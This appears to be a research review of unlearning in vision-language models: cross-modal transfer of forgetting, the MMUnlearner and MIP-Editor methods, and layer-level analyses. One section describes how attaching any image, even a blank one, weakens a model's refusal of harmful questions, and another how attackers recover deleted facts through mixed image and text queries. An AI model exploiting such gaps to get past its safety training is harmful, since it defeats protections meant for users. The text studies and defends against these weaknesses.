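Reversing a question also recovered knowledge. The researchers used pairs of a person and an attribute for which the trained models had answered correctly in both directions. After the same unlearning, the 8B model gave the correct attribute for only 4% of these pairs when asked about the person, but still named the correct person for 60% when given the attribute. For the 4B model, the figures were 40% and 100%.

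Questions that started from a name, a fingerprint or a face recovered different facts. On Qwen3-VL-2B, names recovered 25% of the attributes that the trained model had learned, fingerprints 41% and faces 55%. In total, 71% of the attributes could be recovered from at least one of the three, so testing only one would have missed much of what remained. Although most of the training data included images, questions with images still recovered more than text-only questions.

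Recovery also varied by attribute. Across the runs with *MMUnlearner*, at least one route recovered the forgotten person's gender every time and their medication 99% of the time, but their address only 32% of the time and their ID number 31%. Much of this difference arises because many people share the same answer for some attributes. The medication is "None" for 41 of the 60 people, so a model can answer correctly without retaining information about the person. An ID number belongs to one person, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the model still stores the link between the two.

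The researchers also conclude that unlearning can make it easier to link two pieces of evidence to one person. On the 2B model, correct answers to binding questions rose from 43% to between 70% and 93%, depending on the version of *MMUnlearner*. But the model may just have become more likely to answer yes, which is the right answer to every binding question. In two of the three versions, the rate for retained people also rose, from 34% to about 74%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to all 480 binding questions before it had learned about any of the people.

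Attackers can also gain by combining images and text. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark UnLOK-VQA and recovered deleted answers in 45.5% of attacks that used both, compared with 39% for text alone and 32% for images alone.

### Forgetting the face on purpose

*MMUnlearner* defines successful unlearning as leaving a model unable to recognise a person in pictures but still able to see everything else in them and answer typed questions about the person. The paper argues that a vision-language model adds visual recognition to a language model that already has its own knowledge, so unlearning should remove the recognition and keep that knowledge intact.

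The method starts from GADiff and restricts which weights the forgetting part can change. For each weight, it compares the squared gradient of the loss on image questions about the person, $T$, with the squared gradient on everything to preserve, $P$, which includes typed questions about the same person:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{(\nabla \mathcal{L}^{T})^2}{(\nabla \mathcal{L}^{P})^2} \geq 1\right]$$

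The mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that matters at least as much for recognising the person as for the knowledge to be preserved, and 0 otherwise. Gradient ascent changes only the weights where $m$ is 1, but training on retained examples can still change every weight.

The next table gives accuracy on MLLMU-Bench's invented people, in percent. Both methods trained on image questions only.

| Model and method | Forgotten people, image | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, text |
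|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B**, original | 45.8 | 38.4 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| *MMUnlearner* | 31.2 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| **Qwen2-VL-7B**, original | 55.2 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.4 | 46.7 | 57.6 |
| *MMUnlearner* | 44.0 | 54.4 | 55.7 |

*MMUnlearner* came closer to its goal than gradient ascent on both models. In one example, the unlearned model was shown a picture of Anika Graves, an architect, and said she was a marine biologist, but it gave her correct year of birth when asked in text. Models unlearned with the four other methods in the comparison recognised her as an architect but got the year wrong.

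Gradient ascent lowered scores on text-only questions about forgotten people more than scores on the image questions used for training. For LLaVA, this was mostly general damage, because text-only scores for retained people fell by nearly as much. For Qwen2-VL, text-only scores fell 8.3 points for forgotten people and 1.0 for retained ones. This looks like real transfer from images to text, the direction that also worked better in UNLINK-VL. Under the definition used for *MMUnlearner*, such transfer is an unwanted side effect.

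The mask made little difference for real people. In PPU-Bench's complete task, *MMUnlearner* cut accuracy on image questions to 14.1% and left accuracy on typed questions at 62.4%, but GADiff got almost the same result without a mask. When the task was to forget only sensitive facts, *MMUnlearner* lowered typed accuracy from 60.2% to 31.0%, although it is designed to preserve typed answers. The contents of the retain set evidently mattered more than the mask.

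*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also adopts the narrower goal of removing only visual knowledge, but notes that researchers still disagree over whether unlearning should remove textual knowledge too. Its method freezes the language model, as Wang and colleagues do, so answers to text-only questions stay the same.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, address cases where a person asks for deletion by name but the company no longer has any pictures of them. *SPACE* uses a written description to find public images of similar but different subjects and trains on those. It reports that models lost the ability to identify the target in pictures but kept their text-only knowledge. A written request can therefore lead to visual forgetting, but the forgetting comes from training on substitute images, not from text-only unlearning.

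### When a request covers every route

Visual forgetting is designed to leave answers to typed questions unchanged. Even to stop a stranger from using a snapshot to identify someone, it has to work on photographs outside the forget set, and GADiff on Gemma largely failed on those.

European law points towards the broader goal of removing both visual and textual knowledge. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Article 4 defines such data by its connection to an identifiable person, not by the form of the query used to retrieve it. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* infers from the law a design principle that deletion should prevent recovery from any remaining evidence, but it cites no court ruling in support.

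A deletion request can also cover only some facts about a person but apply to both typed and image questions. For PPU-Bench's personalised task, Guang and colleagues asked three language models to choose, as Jimi Hendrix, which of 24 facts he would want removed. The models picked between six and nine, mostly about childhood trauma, family and his time in the military, and kept his music. For such a request, erasing the face would also block image questions about his music, while the model could still answer typed questions about the facts he wanted removed. These choices were simulated, though, and real people might choose differently.

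*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* proposes meeting the broader goal in two steps, first removing the visual knowledge and then unlearning from text. The second step is necessary because a frozen language model still contains every fact. But the two steps cover only the face and the name. The individual-level results suggest that questions using neither, such as a reversed question or one with a clue from a friend's profile, need separate tests.

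The broadest standard also counts what a model can infer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MEMLEAK*, applied it to AI agents that store facts about their users outside the model's weights. After deleting a fact and all images tagged to it, they could still recover 12% of 300 facts from the user's other images, and none without images. In one case, images of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast revealed a deleted preference for diving in warm water. Deleting related images too reduced the rate to 2%, but it also removed 21% of the images the user had meant to keep.

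## How a name and a picture lead to the same fact inside the model

Text-only unlearning may have transferred poorly to photographs in UNLINK-VL because models retrieve a stored fact differently when given a photograph instead of a name. Experiments on the inner layers of vision-language models partly support this explanation. In LLaVA, a name activates stored facts in the early layers, but a picture largely does not. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, pictures seem to use the same early layers as names, so this difference can't fully explain the results for Qwen3-VL in UNLINK-VL.

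### Learning in one modality and recalling in the other

If a model can recall from a picture only part of what it learned from text, unlearning from text may transfer to pictures just as incompletely. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* tests both kinds of transfer in a controlled experiment with 100 invented people. The researchers sampled each person's features, such as hairstyle, clothes and facial expression, from about 68 million possible combinations. An image generator made the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 described them in the tone of someone talking about a friend. Each person had 100 pictures and 100 descriptions for training, and one of each for testing.

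The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to name the people from only descriptions or only pictures, then tested it on both. The ranges below cover three versions of each model, which differ in how they learned another fact about each person.

| Learned the names from | Correct names, given a description | Correct names, given a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

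Learning transferred in both directions, but better from pictures to text than from text to pictures. With one test picture per person, 35% is about 35 people, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 45%. The difference between the two directions is too large to be due to chance.

More varied training examples and larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, raised accuracy in both modalities but barely changed how much of that accuracy transferred from one modality to the other. Adding picture-caption pairs improved transfer only if they showed similar invented people. Ordinary captioned photographs didn't help, and neither did a prompt telling the model to recall what it had learned in the other modality.

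In this test the name was the answer, whereas in UNLINK-VL it is part of the question. A further experiment is closer to asking for Taylor Swift's birthplace, because the answer is a fact about the person. Each invented person had a random three-digit favourite number, which the model learned from the name, the pictures or the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of numbers the model got right.

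| Names learned from | Numbers learned from | Asked with the name | Asked with a picture | Asked with a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Names | 99 | 65 | 27 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 7 | 100 | 50 |
| Descriptions | Names | 99 | 5 | 11 |
| Descriptions | Descriptions | 8 | 31 | 100 |

The model in the top row could name everyone from a picture and give nearly everyone's number from the name, but it did not always combine the two steps, and gave the right number for only 65% of the pictures. When the model had learned the numbers from pictures, it gave only 7% of them in answer to a name. For most of these people, training the model to forget the number given the name would have removed nothing, because the model already couldn't produce the number that way, and it would still have given the number when shown the picture.

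For the unlearning experiment, the researchers first tried gradient ascent, but it was hard to tune and damaged the model. They instead retrained the model to call each person by a different name and measured how often it still gave the original one. Accuracy fell by a similar proportion in both modalities when the model unlearned in the one it had learned from, but when it unlearned in the other, accuracy fell mostly in that other modality. In the paper's plot of these drops against each other, the results for the model that learned and unlearned from descriptions lie close to the line of equal loss.

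One plausible explanation is that the model trained on descriptions uses the same learned association when it sees a picture, so overwriting that association changes its answers to both. A model trained on pictures, however, can attach a new name to the description and keep the old one for the picture. This is an inference from the models' answers, since the researchers did not look inside the models. Relabelling also teaches a competing answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that the old name is gone.

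UNLINK-VL's results don't fit this pattern, although its models probably learned most of their facts from text. One difference is that its typed questions include the name, so the important step is retrieving a fact from a name or a face.

### The gap between recognising someone and recalling a fact

A model can recognise a person in a picture, know a fact about that person and still fail to give it. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Their dataset, PopVQA, has 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions about each subject. They asked each model for facts about only the subjects it had named correctly from their pictures, once using the name and once using the picture.

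| Model | Subjects recognised | Correct by name | Correct by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B lost nearly 18 points when a picture replaced the name, and Qwen2-VL lost about 4. A picture can also help a model guess, for example when an athlete's national shirt suggests a native language, so recall from pictures may be somewhat harder than these losses indicate. When asked for a subject's spouse or parent, the models often named the subject instead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that by the time a model has identified the person in the picture, too few layers remain to look up anything else.

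One experiment tested when LLaVA reads a subject's identity from the image vectors. The researchers ran the model on two pictures, for example one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. At a chosen layer, they replaced the image vectors from the James picture with those from the logo and let the model finish. If it answered "Spotify", it must have read the identity after the swap. When the swap was at layer 14 of 32 or earlier, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the substitute. At about layer 20, its answers switched back to the original subject, so later swaps came too late to change them.

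A second intervention blocked attention from the question and the answer to the image. Blocking it in the last third of the layers had little effect, but blocking it in the whole second half destroyed the model's ability to recognize the subject. The two interventions show that the middle layers pass on the subject's identity. They don't show that the late arrival of the identity causes the failure to recall facts, because in both, the model only had to name the subject.

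Cohen and colleagues also found evidence that late recognition, their explanation for the gap between names and pictures, is not the whole cause. They froze the image vectors at an early layer to stop the language model processing them further before layer 20. Even when they froze the vectors from the very start, the LLaVA-MORE model with the SigLIP encoder still recognised almost half of its subjects. If late recognition were the only cause, the gap should have been smaller for these easily recognised subjects, but it was slightly larger, at 18.3 points compared with 17.0 for the others.

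The result is less clear when the drop in accuracy is measured as a proportion. The models were also more accurate on the easily recognised subjects when given their names, so they had more accuracy to lose. On these subjects, the SigLIP version lost 44% of its by-name accuracy when given a picture instead, compared with 50% on the rest. The CLIP version lost 41% and 45%. Early recognition may help a little, but most of the gap between names and pictures remains. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity can be present in the image vectors early on but not reach the words of the question in time.

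### Early layers that a picture can miss

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Earlier research on text-only models found that recalling a fact from a name depends on both:

1. Attention and MLPs in the early layers process the words of the name. The MLPs add information about the subject, such as the country a glacier is in.
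2. Middle and late layers use this information at the end of the question to produce the answer.

A picture gives the early layers no name to process, so the model must first turn the image into a representation of the subject, then use that to recall the fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, call this a two-hop problem. They argue that LLaVA completes the first hop after the layers that would perform the second.

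They tested 14 vision-language models, each on 1,000 questions about subjects it had recognised. Eleven scored lower when given a picture of the subject than their underlying language models did when given its name. The table shows the percentage accuracy for six of them, first for direct answers and then for answers after written reasoning.

| Model | By name, direct | By picture, direct | By name, reasoning | By picture, reasoning |
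|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

For LLaVA and most of the others, the scores by name come from the original language model before image training, so damage from that training could explain some of the loss. But Cohen and colleagues asked the same LLaVA-1.5-7B both questions and still found a large gap, so such damage can't be the only cause.

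Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers involved. They added noise to the name or the image, and compared each layer's activations with those from a clean run. Let $H_\ell(t,d)$ be number $d$ in the output of an attention or MLP block at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $G_\ell(t,d)$ the gradient, which estimates how a small change in that number would affect the model's prediction. The score for the block is

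$$a_\ell(t) = \left|\sum_d G_\ell(t,d)\left(H_\ell^{\text{clean}}(t,d) - H_\ell^{\text{noisy}}(t,d)\right)\right|$$

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. A high score means that restoring the clean output should bring the prediction much closer to the original.

With names, all the language models had high scores at two sites, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. With pictures, the LLaVA models had high scores only at the later site. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had high scores at both, so they seem to process a picture in the same layers as a name.

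The researchers then intervened on the LLaVA models. For each model, they chose 100 questions that it had answered wrongly from a picture but that its original language model had answered correctly from the name. Copying the early MLP outputs from the run with the name into the run with the picture corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the same outputs to random positions corrected 16%. A third method, which moved the model's own later image representations back to earlier layers, corrected 13%.

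So LLaVA can use information that a name produces in the early layers but a picture often doesn't. But 35% is a favourable estimate, because the researchers chose the position using the language model's answer and reported the best range of layers. The copied outputs may also have contained the fact itself, in which case the intervention supplied the answer rather than repairing the model's ability to find it.

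The evidence that LLaVA recognises subjects too late is correlational. Venhoff and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to identify which of 50 ImageNet categories a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout. But a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use. ImageNet categories are also mostly kinds of animals and objects, and recognising a particular person may take more layers.

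The connector's output fits the same account. In LLaVA, the image vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.08 with word embeddings, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The language model has to transform these vectors substantially before its representation of a person's photograph resembles its representation of their name.

### What this predicts for an update trained on names

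If text-only unlearning changes only how LLaVA's early layers respond to Taylor Swift's name, it should have little effect on a question that uses her photograph instead. Changing the later layers, which turn the recalled fact into an answer, should affect the model's answers whether the question uses her name or her photograph.

If pictures use the same early layers as names in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma, text-only unlearning should carry over to pictures better in those models than in LLaVA. UNLINK-VL did not include LLaVA, so it can't test this difference. But text-only unlearning transferred poorly in Qwen3-VL-8B, even though that model had recalled facts almost equally well from names and photographs. This result is a problem for a simple version of the account.

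A name and a face can use different weights in the same layer, because their vectors can activate different neurons in that layer's MLP. Text-only unlearning could then change the model's response to the name without changing its response to the face. Qwen3-VL may also recall facts differently from Qwen2.5-VL. Attribution patching before and after unlearning could help decide between these explanations, especially if researchers then restored the original activations one layer at a time.

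A simpler test is to have the model identify the subject in writing before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues prompted models to do this so that they could continue from a written name. The change raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictures from 28% to 43% but did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. After text-only unlearning, the same step could lower accuracy instead. A model that answers correctly from a photograph might fail once it has written "Taylor Swift", because it would then be using the route from name to fact that unlearning had damaged.

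Newer reasoning models may depend heavily on identifying the subject of a picture before recalling facts about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), errors on picture questions came mainly from failures to recognise the subject. General descriptions of the image helped only slightly, while clues to the subject's identity helped much more. If these models usually write the name before recalling a fact, text-only unlearning may transfer to image inputs better in them than in models that answer directly.

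*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) examines knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, in models that can both write and generate images. After a text edit, the images reflected the new fact only an eighth to a quarter as often as the written answers did. This doesn't measure the route from a picture to a fact, because the image is the output. Some edits also failed when a text question was reworded, and a model may recall the new fact but be unable to draw it clearly.

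*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied edits to image questions, also found that text and image representations were most sensitive to editing at different layers. Editing both kinds of representation updated facts effectively but damaged other abilities, so the method adds a gate that limits when the text edit applies. A text-only update has no equivalent way to act on the layers that matter most for images.

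### Why adding an image can weaken refusal

An image can disrupt refusal even when the model doesn't need it to understand the request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) used 1,110 harmful questions from VLSafe, each with a harmless picture irrelevant to the answer. A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and the table gives the percentage that were.

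| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Question and written caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Question and picture | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Question and blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Question and picture, after correction | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

A blank image weakened refusal about as much as a real one, so the content of the picture can't explain the effect. The researchers found that the models' final hidden states formed separate groups for inputs with and without an image. They suggested that an image moves the hidden states away from those on which the language model learned to refuse.

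To test this, they estimated the shift and reversed it while the model was running, without further training. Let $h_{\text{image}}$ be the hidden state for a question with its picture, $h_{\text{blank}}$ the state for the same question with a blank image, and $h_{\text{text}}$ the state for the question alone. The corrected state is

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

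where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Computing a separate shift for each question gave the results in the bottom row of the table. One common direction for the whole dataset worked almost as well, reducing LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 5.4%. The correction worked best on all 32 layers. When the researchers applied it only to layers 5 to 24, 17% of the answers were still unsafe.

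This intervention can bring back refusals by changing the hidden states, but it may do more than undo the effect of the image. On a set of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 12.7% of the time without an image, 21.5% with one, and only 4.6% after correction. The corrected model was safer than the text-only model it was supposed to match. In one example, it replied to a harmful question about skiing with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean", which is safe but may reflect confusion. Its scores on two tests of usefulness fell by about two points.

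When the harmful content is in the picture itself, the model also has to recognise it. Xu and colleagues found that models refused toxic captions far more often than matching pictures. Training on images had not damaged refusal in text, since LLaVA-1.6 refused captions about as often as its original language model did (51.9% and 52.5% for descriptions of guns).

The researchers looked for the layers where refusal begins by tracking when words such as "sorry" gained the most probability. They then stopped the model from attending to the toxic words in a caption, a few layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they did this in the layers they had identified. However, the prompt they used to find those layers told the model to say "Sorry" if the input was toxic, so the layers may partly reflect how the model follows that instruction.

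In the same layers, the hidden states for pictures differed considerably from those for captions with the same meaning. Adding the average caption state to every image vector increased refusals, again most strongly in those layers. This is good evidence that the layers can trigger a refusal if they receive the right representation. It doesn't prove that the model had failed to recognise the harmful object, because the added caption state also contained information about what the picture showed.

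Xu and colleagues then trained a new model to bring the hidden states of pictures closer to those of their captions. The new model refused 9% to 31% of the toxic pictures, depending on the kind of content, while LLaVA-1.6 refused at most 2%. Averaged over the seven kinds, its refusal rate was about 63% of the original language model's rate on the captions. Some of the new refusals were excessive. For example, the model declined to describe a man drinking beer.

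Stronger safety training in text did not have the same effect. When the researchers built a vision-language model on a language model that had already received extra safety training, it refused only 3% to 11% of the pictures. Text-only unlearning is applied to a model that can already process images. This difference, along with visual leakage in some of the test prompts, may help explain why unlearning transferred better in the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues.

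The size of the mismatch between image and text may also matter across models. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger gap between image and text embeddings gave more unsafe answers. The gap appeared in pretraining and remained after fine-tuning. This result is a correlation across models, whereas the corrections to hidden states directly change one model's behaviour.

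Applying the same correction to every image can work for refusal because the same response suits many harmful requests. It is unlikely to work as well for facts, because shifting every photograph's representation in the same direction would not help the model distinguish Taylor Swift from another singer. Venhoff and colleagues had to copy information about each subject separately, and even then they recovered only about a third of the missing answers.

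### Editing the text and image paths separately

If text and images use different neurons, an unlearning method might need to change both sets. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a method called MIP-Editor on this idea. It works in three steps:

1. Find a path of influential neurons through the MLPs for typed questions, and another for questions with images. The method goes layer by layer and uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron, together with those already chosen, affects the answer.
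2. Set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero.
3. Train only those neurons, using the forget set and the retain set.

The last step uses a form of RMU, with a random target for the hidden state. If $h_0(x)$ is the original hidden state for a forget example $x$ and $u$ a random direction of length 1, the forgetting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|h(x) - \lambda\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u\right\|^2\right]$$

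where $\lambda$ sets the size of the target. Other terms keep the hidden states for retained examples close to the originals and train the model on their correct answers.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the invented people in MLLMU-Bench, 5% of whom the model was supposed to forget. They also ran versions that used only one of the paths. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, first for forgotten people and then for retained people.

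| Path edited | Questions with an image | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 / 37.7 | 49.6 / 47.2 |
| Text only | 36.0 / 31.6 | 41.6 / 46.0 |
| Image only | 32.0 / 33.5 | 49.6 / 47.6 |
| Both | 4.8 / 58.2 | 9.3 / 36.3 |

Editing the text path lowered accuracy on questions about forgotten people by 8 points when the questions were typed, but by only 3 when they used images. It also lowered accuracy on image questions about retained people by 6 points, so there is no sign that targeted forgetting transferred to images. Editing the image path lowered accuracy on image questions but did not change it on typed ones. Li and colleagues conclude that consistent forgetting requires editing both paths.

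The results only partly fit separate routes. If typed questions depended mainly on the text path, editing that path alone should have removed most of the typed answers, but accuracy on them was still 41.6%. Editing both paths reduced it to 9.3%. The paper appears to place the image path in the image encoder, which typed questions don't use. If so, adding the image path can't explain the extra forgetting on typed questions, and something else about the training must have differed between the runs. Editing the image path alone also couldn't have affected typed questions, whatever the routes inside the language model.

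The very low scores should also be interpreted with caution, because 4.8% is far below chance. The model may have learned to avoid the correct answer or stopped giving valid answers on the forget set. For retained people, accuracy rose by 20 points with images, probably because the method trained on them again, but fell by 11 points on typed questions.

Forgetting was less consistent in the other tests. When Qwen had to forget 10% of the people, its accuracy on them fell from 37.2% to 5.2% with images, but only from 54.8% to 36.4% on typed questions. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to forget 5%, its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 38.4% with images and from 50.4% to 36.8% on typed questions. Pictures most clearly bypass the early layers that names use in LLaVA, yet editing separate paths worked less well on it than on Qwen.
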